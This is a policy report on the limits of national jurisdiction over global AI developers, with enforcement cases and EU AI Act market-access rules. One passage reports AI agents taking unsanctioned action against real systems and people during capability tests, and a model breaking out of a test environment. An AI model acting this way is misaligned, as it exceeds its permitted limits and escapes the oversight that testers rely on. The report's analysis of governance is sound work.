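# Limits of national jurisdiction over global AI developers, and how smaller states can still shape AI safety

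## Where advanced AI is built and who can regulate its builders

A handful of companies in the United States and China build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, but people use them and suffer harm from them nearly everywhere. Most governments therefore have to deal with a technology whose developers are outside their jurisdiction. In December 2026 the UK's Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, took a pessimistic view, calling frontier AI "not something any one country could pass a law for", according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*.

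A government's power to regulate AI depends on whom its law addresses, and when. Many companies in different countries contribute to a model, from manufacturing the chips to serving users. A government can give direct orders to a company that has its headquarters, staff or machines in the government's territory, because it can fine the company, seize the machines or prosecute the staff if the company refuses. It needs indirect leverage over any other company.

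### From chip to user

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the chips that provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip. The US government can regulate Nvidia. Taiwan's government can regulate TSMC, which gives it authority over factories that nearly all frontier developers depend on, even though Taiwan has no frontier developer of its own.

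*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts 72% of the AI computing power ("compute") added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. A company may build data centres outside its home country, and the host government can then give orders about the building and the machines in it, whoever owns them.

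The next step is training, in which a developer runs large amounts of data through a model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, until it performs well. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the leading developers, all American: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. At the end of 2025 they used the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million, roughly seventeen times as many as two years earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. These companies are also American, so the US government could regulate training through them as well as through the developers.

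Chips alone don't explain why so few companies lead. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the five developers used only a little over a third. Epoch AI also thinks most AI compute probably goes elsewhere, though the top developers may capture a much larger share within a few years. Leadership in model capabilities is more concentrated than compute. On Epoch's capabilities index, every frontier model since 2023 came from a US developer, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

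After the main training run, the same developer makes the model safer by training it further to refuse dangerous requests and by adding filters and monitoring. The developer's home government again has the most direct influence. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government networks. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI have weaker offensive cyber abilities, and that Tencent cut such functions from its Hy4 model before release. The ban was still a draft, but Beijing already requires companies to pass a government safety review before introducing a generative AI service in China, as Huang and Li explain in *China Weighs Limits on the AI Models American Companies Love*.

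Many users never hold a copy of the model. They reach it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, while the model runs on machines that the developer or a cloud company controls. Whoever runs those machines can cut users off, and so can a government with power over the operator. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control directive to bar every foreign national, inside or outside the country, from two of its models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disputed the grounds but complied. It could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Writers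 at the law and policy journal Just Security called the breadth of the order unprecedented, though the Commerce Department had used the same type of letter before.

Other companies build products on top of hosted models, and a single product can use both American and Chinese models. Huang and Li report that the delivery company DoorDash sends its most complex tasks to Anthropic's Fable and lower-level work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Nearly every government can directly regulate some of the companies that build such products, and some deployers (the hospitals, banks and ministries that use AI in their own work).

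Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can download, run without supervision and adapt. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that developers cannot recall these models, because copies remain online, and that Chinese laboratories supply practically all the world's up-to-date open language models. In the first months of 2026, the best open models lagged the leading closed ones by only four months on average, according to Epoch AI's index. Beijing can forbid publication or demand changes before a Chinese laboratory releases a model, but no order to the developer affects the copies once it is released. Each government can then act only against people and machines within its own reach.

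Beijing has not settled how much openness it wants. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping's speech on AI in July called for both open source and "security and controllability". Alibaba has since kept back the weights of its newest flagship. The export proposal could restrict "world-leading" models overseas. But according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026), a social media account with ties to Chinese state television wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already won clearance to release theirs, and that access through an API or web application would stay exempt. If that exemption survives, Beijing is probably less worried about foreigners using Chinese models than about losing control of the weights.

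### Developer states and smaller states

A developer state is a country where frontier developers are headquartered, currently the United States and China. A smaller state is any country or bloc that hosts none, however rich or populous, so the term includes the European Union, Japan and India as well as Kenya and Peru. Many writers say "middle power" instead. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, offer a workable test. A jurisdiction hosts no frontier developer if, by published outside estimates, no company headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations by 30 July 2026. The threshold comes from a Californian statute, Senate Bill 53. Its obvious weakness is that it is fixed while the leaders' compute multiplies, so a company could one day cross it while falling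 further behind.

France and Canada fall just short of hosting frontier developers. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues place both below the frontier. France can therefore give direct orders to a model developer, but not to a frontier one. According to Brookings, Mistral relies increasingly on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers. This leaves it exposed to decisions made in the United States.

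The UK is a borderline case because Google DeepMind has its main laboratories in London, where British law binds its people and premises, but it belongs to Google, an American company that owns the computers and allocates them among its businesses. A British order could stop work in London while a finished model kept running on machines elsewhere. In LBC's *UK 'cannot put the brakes on AI' using domestic legislation*, Reynolds places the frontier firms in the United States.

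China's place on the list looks less secure if capability is the only measure. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts European developers 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, which overlaps with Epoch's figure for Chinese developers, although the comparison is rough because the two estimates use different methods. China's output is a better reason to keep it on the list. Stanford HAI counts 35 notable Chinese models in 2025, compared with 59 American and eight South Korean ones. China also has a near-monopoly on current open-weight models, so Beijing's decisions affect users abroad in a way that no European government's do.

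It is unclear whether advanced AI will be built in more places. Officials told Axios in June 2026 that Japanese as well as Chinese models had come closer to the American frontier in cyber capability, and faster than intelligence agencies had expected (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026). But the gap in spending is large. Brookings expects capital spending by the five big American technology companies to pass $700 billion in 2026, whereas the EU's programme for up to seven very large AI data centres has at most €10 billion in public funding. Negele and colleagues estimate that Europe hosts only about 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Still, the Japanese and Chinese models were much cheaper than the American ones, so money may be less of a barrier than these figures suggest.

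### Why the point of control matters for safety

A model gets its abilities in training, and every product that uses the model inherits them. Schwab and colleagues argue that because one model serves many purposes, nobody can see the full range of its abilities from a single application. Their example is sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can generate it depends on the training data and safety tuning, and if it can, people can generate it wherever the model is available. A government that can regulate only applications has to deal with the ability after it exists, one application at a time.

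Safeguards added after training help, but they mostly suppress an ability rather than remove it. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic said in June that this is why it also monitors how people use Fable and keeps customer data for 30 days. This kind of monitoring works only if the model runs on machines the developer can watch. Ding and Anderson note that hackers like open-weight models because they can run them locally and change the settings.

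How much acting late costs depends on the kind of harm.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI by people to cause harm. According to Ding and Anderson, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. In such cases, the attacker, the developer and the computer running the model may all be outside the victim's country, so domestic rules on AI use do little for the victim. The provider of a hosted model can at least close the attacker's account, but the best chance to intervene with an open-weight model is before its release, when the developer and its home government can still act.

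Accidents are unintended failures in a system used for its ordinary purpose, such as when a hospital's software misses a tumour or a bank's model freezes the wrong accounts. Smaller states have the most power over this kind of failure because the hospital and the bank have local addresses, licences they could lose, and regulators who already know them. A government can require checks from them without help from the company that trained the model. But if the fault is in the model itself, the government may be unable to get it fixed.

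Schwab and colleagues use the term "loss of control" for systems that people cannot reliably correct, interrupt or shut down, that resist or get around human oversight, or that improve themselves recursively. Tests have shown early signs of such behaviour. In July 2026 two frontier developers and the UK's AI Security Institute, the public body that tests models for dangerous abilities, each published accounts of AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events across ten test runs. Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot's Kimi K3 also broke out of one of the institute's test environments, but did not then try to breach other companies' websites.

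Incidents like these can happen before a developer offers the model to any customer, so a rule that takes effect when a product enters a national market comes too late. At that stage, only a government with jurisdiction over the developer or the computers running the model can intervene. That is the US government for tests inside OpenAI or Anthropic, and the UK government for the institute's own tests.

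## How a state's legal power over a foreign company works and where it stops

Lawyers divide jurisdiction, a state's legal power over people and conduct, into three parts. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make a rule, jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to try a case under it, and jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel obedience, for example by seizing money or arresting someone. The distinction matters mainly when a company is abroad, because a government usually has all three powers over a company at home. The UK Parliament can make a rule for a developer in San Francisco, and a British tribunal can find that the developer broke it, but British bailiffs can't go to the developer's office and seize its computers.

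### What a state may regulate

International law accepts several grounds for a state's power to make laws. The oldest is territory, which lets a state regulate what happens on its soil, whoever does it. A state may also regulate its own nationals, including its companies, wherever they operate. The protective principle covers acts abroad that threaten the state itself, such as counterfeiting its currency. The effects doctrine covers conduct abroad that has substantial consequences at home.

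American courts developed the effects doctrine in antitrust law. In *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), Judge Learned Hand held that US law covered agreements foreign companies made abroad if the agreements were meant to affect American imports and did. Other governments resented this for decades, and in 1980 Britain passed a law that forbids its courts to enforce some American antitrust judgments. Britain now uses similar reasoning to regulate foreign websites.

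Most rules aimed at foreign technology companies rest on territory, effects or a mixture of the two. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers a company with no European office if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. The EU AI Act, covered in the next section, has a similarly broad scope. Mayer Brown's *Legal Grounds for Challenging the Overreach of European Regulations on US-Based Companies* (2025) gives the example of a Texas software company that becomes subject to a list of European duties by selling a CV-screening tool to a single French employer. The law firm objects that a product's incidental availability in Europe is too weak a connection to justify these duties.

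Courts have been fairly receptive to regulators' arguments. In February 2026 the Court of Appeal for British Columbia upheld a finding that Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, had broken the province's privacy law. *Beyond BC* (Feltrin, 2026) explains that collecting residents' personal information is likely to create a sufficient link to the province for its law to apply, even if the company has stopped doing business there.

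The classic authority on these limits is the *Lotus* case. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France protested, but in 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled for Turkey, with the president casting the deciding vote after the judges split evenly. The court held that states have wide freedom to apply their laws to conduct abroad. Many lawyers now think that went too far, and that a state needs a real link of the kinds described above. But the court also held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, for instance under a treaty, and almost nobody disputes that. Turkey could try the officer because he had sailed into its port, but it could not have sent police to France to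 arrest him.

Angola's draft AI law shows how easily a state can write a law that covers foreign companies. According to the news site iAfrica, it would cover any system that "affects the public interest of Angola or the rights of Angolan citizens", wherever the system was built or runs. That wording could cover a model trained in California, hosted in Ireland and used by an Angolan citizen in Lisbon. The only link to Angola would be the user's citizenship, which states accept as a ground for jurisdiction mainly over serious crimes such as terrorism.

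iAfrica argues that technology companies can't easily dismiss a market of 36 million people, but also notes that it is an open question whether Angola can enforce the rules. Angola could order its telecoms operators to block a service, or fine an Angolan bank for using it. Neither step needs such a broad claim, because the operators and the bank are in Angola anyway.

### One fine, from decision to payment

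Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. One of its targets is 4chan, an American message board. Although the case isn't about AI, a fine on an AI developer would go through the same steps, and both sides have argued their positions in public.

Ofcom's claim to jurisdiction began with 4chan's UK audience. About 1.4 million of the site's more than 20 million monthly visitors, or 7%, are in the UK, according to Katten's *Dear Ofcom, Your Case Is Legally Void* (2026). Ofcom asked 4chan for information in spring 2025 and got no reply. It fined the site £20,000 in October, and daily penalties raised the total to £26,000. In March 2026 it added £520,000 in fines. Of this, £450,000 was for having no age checks to keep children away from pornography, according to Ofcom's *4chan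 fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography*. The rest was for failing to assess the risk of illegal content and for gaps in the terms of service. Ofcom also threatened further penalties of up to £800 a day.

A regulator has to serve its decision, which means delivering it in a form the law recognises. Ofcom emailed its notices to 4chan. 4chan argued that they should have gone through the treaty under which Britain and the United States help each other with legal matters, and that without proper service they have no legal effect in America. This argument would have been much harder to make if 4chan had a London office where Ofcom could deliver the papers.

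Some laws try to get around this problem by making foreign companies appoint a local representative. The GDPR requires one from most companies it covers that have no European office. The AI Act requires one from foreign providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The representative checks the company's technical documents, gives the authorities information and cooperates with them, according to William Fry's *A Practical Guide to the Extraterritorial Reach of the AI Act*. If a representative for a high-risk system thinks the company is breaking the Act, they can resign and must then tell the regulator.

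The Irish law firm William Fry is too optimistic in saying that the duty to appoint an EU representative means there is always someone within the EU whom the authorities can hold accountable. A representative gives the regulator someone to contact, but may have none of the company's money. In *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions* (2021), the English High Court held that a GDPR representative is not liable for the breaches of the company it represents. A company that ignores the main rules can also ignore the duty to appoint a representative. In May 2023, Austria's data protection authority ordered Clearview to name one (EDPB, *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI*, 2023). A year later, the Dutch authority found that Clearview still had none.

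If the company doesn't pay its fine, the regulator looks for assets to seize. Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine* (2026) calls this relatively straightforward when the company has assets in the UK. Ofcom asks a British court to confirm the debt, and bailiffs can then seize and sell the assets. When the company has no British assets, Ofcom often has to work with foreign police and private investigators to find out who owns what. Some companies have deliberately made this harder by incorporating in places where the public register reveals little. 4chan told a US court that it has no presence, infrastructure or operations outside the United States, so it apparently had no assets in Britain to seize.

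That leaves a request to a court in the company's home country.

### Why American courts don't collect foreign fines

US courts generally refuse such requests under a long-standing rule. In *The Antelope* (1825), Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that no country's courts carry out the penal laws of another. The Supreme Court explained in *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892) that a foreign law is penal if it punishes an offence against the public rather than compensating a person who suffered harm. A regulator's fine, which goes to the treasury, counts as penal. Most US states have also adopted model legislation on foreign money judgments that excludes fines and other penalties. Private damages claims follow different rules, which the section on liability covers.

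American courts refuse to collect foreign fines because a judge who did so would be carrying out another government's policy. A judge who collected only some of them would have to decide which governments' policies deserve support. English courts apply the same principle. In 1988 the Court of Appeal in London refused to enforce an American judgment over a bail bond because the debt arose from a criminal prosecution. Countries can agree to collect each other's fines, as EU members do for some financial penalties, but Britain has no such agreement with the United States for Ofcom's fines.

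The US Constitution gives 4chan another defence. 4chan and Kiwi Farms, another American forum, sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025 to stop it from enforcing the Act against them. They lost in September 2026, when Judge Rudolph Contreras ruled that Ofcom, as part of a foreign state, is immune from such a suit, according to Curcio's *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (2026). He wrote that the forums had tried to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan's case against Britain's media regulator*.

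The judge then noted that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution. He cited a 1995 case in which a court refused to enforce a British libel judgment because it contravened the First Amendment's protection of speech. He added that courts needn't enforce foreign penal judgments even when no constitutional problem arises. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026), written by 4chan's lawyer, reports these remarks. They don't bind later courts, because Ofcom had not asked anyone to enforce anything, but they are in line with two centuries of American law.

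For an AI developer, the rule about penalties probably matters more than the constitutional defence. How far the First Amendment protects a model's output is unsettled, and some safety duties, such as securing model weights against theft, have little to do with speech. The rule about penalties would still apply to a fine for breaching those duties.

So neither side can use American courts to get what it wants. Ofcom can keep imposing fines that 4chan ignores. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels* reports that when Ofcom repeated its demand for the £520,000 in July 2026, Byrne replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster. In October, Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs that if foreign courts obstruct Ofcom, it will eventually have to accept that it can't recover the money.

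Ofcom can also act entirely inside the UK by asking a British court to make internet providers block a site, or to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw from it. The power applies only while a company is breaking its safety duties, so Ofcom can't use it simply to collect a debt. In a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety suggests that Parliament might change this (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Byrne says that 4chan already expects a block and is willing to accept it. He also says, with some justification, that people would get around it using virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location.

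### Clearview AI and the limits of persistence

4chan's fines are small, but the record of Clearview AI suggests that larger fines don't get more attention from a foreign company. Clearview, based in New York, collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of its database, mostly to police forces. Authorities in France, Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million the following year because Clearview had not shown that it was obeying the French order.

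The Dutch authority followed in May 2024, fining Clearview €30.5 million and issuing four orders to end the violations, according to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. It threatened further penalties of up to €5.1 million if the violations continued. Clearview filed no objection and so lost its right to appeal, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands' DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*.

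Together these penalties come to about €96 million. The privacy group noyb says Clearview ignores them and that European authorities have found no way to enforce them. As far as is publicly known, Clearview has paid nothing. It says it has no office or customers in the EU and that European law doesn't apply to it. According to the Library of Congress' *Netherlands* (2024), the Dutch authority complained that Clearview had knowingly continued after other European regulators punished it.

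Regulators have therefore turned to people they can reach. The Dutch authority banned the use of Clearview in the Netherlands and warned that organisations working with the company could face large fines, Fortune (2024) reported. It also raised the possibility of penalising Clearview's directors personally. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in Austria, where some privacy violations are crimes. If prosecutors take up the case and win, the managers could face prison, especially if they travel to Europe. As in *Lotus*, a state can arrest a foreigner who enters its territory, but this threat mainly works on people who want to visit.

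Britain has spent more than four years on whether it may regulate Clearview. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. Clearview appealed, which, according to noyb, it did in no other European country. In October 2023 a tribunal ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains that Clearview's activities fell within the law's territorial reach, but the tribunal held that they were outside the law's subject matter because Clearview served foreign governments' security and policing work.

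The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025. It held that Clearview's work related to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents, and that selling to foreign police forces did not exempt a private company, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The case was due to return to the lower tribunal for a decision on the fine, but Clearview won permission to appeal. The Court of Appeal heard the case in October 2026 and has not yet published a judgment.

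Clearview now argues that the law covers only companies that monitor people themselves, and that searching a database of faces isn't monitoring. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* reports that Clearview also says the deletion order would put it out of business. The company's lawyers told the court that all 236 of its clients are police, military, law enforcement or national security bodies. If that is right, and few or none of them are in Britain, Clearview would lose its whole business by obeying the order and very little by refusing. Even if the ICO wins every remaining stage of the case, it will still have to collect the fine from a company in New York.

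### Worldwide removal in Australia

In the cases so far, regulators' power stopped at a foreign border. In Australia, a domestic court set the limit. On 15 April 2024, a teenager stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed church service in Sydney. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online content, ordered X Corp, which runs the social network X, to remove 65 posts containing the video. X hid them from users in Australia. The Commissioner said this wasn't enough, because Australians with a VPN could still watch the video, and asked the Federal Court to make X hide the posts worldwide.

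Justice Geoffrey Kennett granted a temporary order in April but refused to extend it on 13 May. The Australian statute required X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove the material. Kennett accepted that worldwide removal might be reasonable in the sense that it would protect Australians better. But he thought that Parliament could not have meant to let an Australian official decide what people in other countries may see, and that foreign courts would probably ignore or disparage such an order. The Commissioner dropped the case in June.

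A regulator in a smaller state might want a developer to take a dangerous open-weight model down everywhere, because people in that state can access a foreign copy as easily as the VPN users could access the video. Under the judge's reasoning in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp*, a general duty in Australian law to take reasonable steps is unlikely to require worldwide removal. Parliament could explicitly impose a worldwide duty, but foreign courts would still have no obligation to help enforce it.

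### Blocking and frozen accounts in Brazil

Brazil got much more from the same company a few months later. Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, had ordered X to block accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking Brazilian democracy. X refused. On 17 August 2024 it closed its Brazilian office, saying Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative, but it kept the service running for its more than 20 million Brazilian users.

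X was in effect trying to put itself in the same position as 4chan, with users in Brazil but nothing there to seize, and it failed. Brazilian law requires companies like X to have a representative in the country, and Moraes gave X 24 hours to name one. When it didn't, on 30 August he ordered telecoms companies to block the service throughout Brazil and set a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day for anyone who used a VPN to get around the block. He also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet company, on the grounds that Elon Musk controlled both businesses.

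In mid-September the court took about 18 million reais from X's and Starlink's bank accounts to cover X's fines. X named a representative a week later and blocked the user accounts Moraes had listed. It also paid further fines, bringing the total to 28.6 million reais, or about $5 million. Moraes restored the service on 8 October.

Moraes used the measures at nearly the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The frozen bank accounts explain how the court got most of the money, but the loss of a large market better explains why X agreed to block user accounts after the court had already been paid. The measures also had drawbacks. Millions of Brazilians lost access to X for more than five weeks, and critics objected that Starlink is a separate company with its own shareholders. Seizing one company's money for another's debts may lead foreign investors to keep less money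 in the country. The company's home government may also retaliate, a risk covered in a later section.

### An Irish office and Grok's training data

Ireland could act against X without a block or a seizure. X serves its European users through a company in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission is its main privacy regulator in the EU. In 2024 X was using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the AI model built by Musk's company xAI. The Commission thought this probably broke the GDPR and went to the Irish High Court in August, using an emergency power for the first time.

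X agreed on 8 August to stop using posts it had collected from European users between 7 May and 1 August. On 4 September it made the promise permanent, and the Commission ended the case without imposing a fine. In April 2025 the Commission opened a fuller inquiry into X's use of European posts to train Grok.

Clearview also collected Europeans' data from the internet and fed it into an AI system, and it faced the same regulation. European authorities have pursued it for years without visible effect. The obvious difference is that X has a company in Dublin, which an Irish court could fine or hold in contempt. But the authorities also asked much more of Clearview. X gave up about three months of one region's posts, whereas Clearview says it would have had to close. Ireland's success doesn't show that a local office lets a regulator control training, because the undertaking covered a set of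 data and left xAI free to train and release Grok.

### What predicts obedience

Ofcom's other cases help separate these factors, because Ofcom was applying the same law to companies in very different positions. By October 2026 it had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million in total. Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2% of the total. One of them was Itai Tech, which ran an AI "nudification" site, as Hoddinott and Storey report in *Adult sites brazenly 'ignore' Ofcom fines*.

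But most of the companies changed what they were doing. Dawes said later that month that nine of the 11 had either introduced the protections Ofcom wanted or withdrawn from the UK, according to LBC's *Ofcom 'chasing down' unpaid social media fines*. Four had left, four had introduced protections, and one had done both. The exact count is uncertain, because a few days earlier she had told MPs that three services were still available and had not dealt with the risks. Even Byrne, who has reason to play up the resistance, writes that Ofcom sent orders to about 200 American platforms and only four refused, all of them his clients.

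Seizable assets therefore mainly predict whether a company will pay, which is different from whether it will obey. Griffiths expects larger companies to pay more often, partly because they are more likely to have property in the UK. Large companies also tend to challenge regulators through legal channels. Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that the three companies went to a British court to challenge Ofcom's demands for data on how they moderate content, and that the court ruled against them.

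Foreign companies seem to decide whether to comply by weighing what they would lose by refusing against what the regulator is asking for. X wanted its Brazilian users back, and blocking some accounts in Brazil was a small concession. A pornography site with British customers can add an age check. Clearview has little or no European revenue to protect and would have to give up its product. The size of a fine matters much less than either of these considerations if the regulator can't collect it. Having local staff makes refusing riskier, as X found in Brazil, although a company that expects trouble can move them out.

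On these measures, the leading American developers are more like Meta than 4chan. OpenAI and Anthropic serve European users through Irish subsidiaries, have offices in London, and earn money from customers in many smaller states. They would probably pay most fines and follow rules they could satisfy with a local change, such as a filter or an age check. A Chinese laboratory that publishes open weights and has no office or paying customers in a country has much less reason to cooperate with that country's regulator.

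An order to change how a developer trains a model would be harder to enforce, because it would affect the product everywhere. None of the companies in these cases gave up anything comparable. A developer that didn't want to comply could instead withdraw from the country, as some of the companies that Ofcom fined did, and under many laws that would end the breach. A foreign suicide forum blocked British visitors but stayed open to everyone else, and Ofcom announced in July 2026 that this was the most the Online Safety Act could achieve.

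## Conditions for entering a national market

Even when a government can't order a developer to do something abroad, it can set market-access rules, which are conditions a company must meet before selling a product in the country, wherever the company is based. For example, the UK Parliament could ban the sale in Britain of any model whose developer had refused to let British inspectors into its San Francisco laboratory. The developer would then have to choose between allowing the inspection and losing its British sales.

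### How a company decides

A company can respond to a national rule in five ways. It can comply everywhere by changing the product for all its customers, or comply locally with a separate version or separate paperwork. It can also delay its launch in the country, leave the market, or ignore the rule and keep selling.

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold's *AI regulation* describes a similar choice as a game between governments and technology companies. They pay particular attention to evasion, in which a company moves the regulated activity abroad but keeps supplying the same customers. For example, Google scanned the books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on the "fair use" exception to copyright. Europeans could use the service, but EU copyright law didn't cover the scanning. An AI developer can do much the same by training its model in a country with lenient rules.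 The EU AI Act tries to prevent this by requiring developers that sell general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever they trained the model.

In the basic case, a company can comply with a national rule, ignore it, or leave the market, and it chooses whichever is most profitable. If it complies, it keeps its profit from the market, minus the cost of complying and the cost of setting a precedent, which is what it expects to lose when other governments see it give way and ask for the same. If it ignores the rule, it keeps the profit minus the losses it expects from fines or a block on the product. If it leaves, it gets nothing.

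These invented figures compare a rule that requires incident reports with one that requires the developer to remove an ability from its model. The reporting rule costs the developer $2 million a year to follow, and the precedent it sets costs another $3 million. The removal rule costs $60 million a year to follow, and the precedent it sets costs another $100 million.

| Invented figures, $ million a year | Large market | Small market |
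|---|---|---|
| Profit from the market | 1,000 | 30 |
| Expected losses from ignoring a rule | 600 | 40 |
| Result of ignoring a rule | 400 | −10 |
| Result of leaving | 0 | 0 |
| Result of following the reporting rule | 995 | 25 |
| Result of following the removal rule | 840 | −130 |

In the large market, the company follows both rules. In the small market, it files the reports but would leave rather than change its model. If the small country's only sanction were a $20,000 fine, the company could ignore either rule and still keep almost the full $30 million, so it would follow neither.

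Suppose the $60 million is the cost of maintaining a separate model for the large market, and changing the model for everyone would cost only $40 million. The company would then change it for everyone, including customers in countries with no rule. The small country could then adopt the same rule without losing the company, which has already paid for the change and set the precedent. So a smaller state can probably get more by copying a large market's conditions than by inventing its own.

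Outsiders can't measure most of these amounts. The cost of setting a precedent is especially hard to check, and companies have an incentive to exaggerate it. Profit is uncertain too, because a developer's expected future earnings in a country may matter more than its current ones. Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media* points out that AI companies expect much of their future growth to come from wealthy markets such as Australia, which gives these countries more leverage than current sales would suggest.

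Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* argues that firms can rationally delay deployment in the EU when they can't predict the legal consequences of a failure. The next section covers delays that users in the EU and the UK have experienced.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU has about 450 million consumers and the most demanding market-access rules for AI models. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. Its rules apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market.

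Since August 2025, these companies have had to document their models for regulators and for businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to meet the documentation duties or, if they are foreign, appoint an EU representative, unless the model is in the higher tier described below. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

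The higher tier is for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this tier if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold from the first section. The Commission can also add models trained with less computation. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

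The Act describes these duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice gives the details in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter requires a written framework for managing risk, evaluations before release, a report on each model, and incident reports with deadlines that depend on severity (Christoph, 2026, *The EU's Real AI Leverage*).

Signing the Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, but Meta has refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send more requests for information to those that haven't signed.

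On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties through its AI Office. Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) describes how the Office can escalate a case. It can first demand documents. If they aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the company to fix the problem, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

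The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. The Commission would have a much better chance of collecting this than Ofcom had with 4chan. But the power to withdraw a model may matter more, because it puts a company's future sales in Europe at risk.

### The first four months of enforcement

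The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them.

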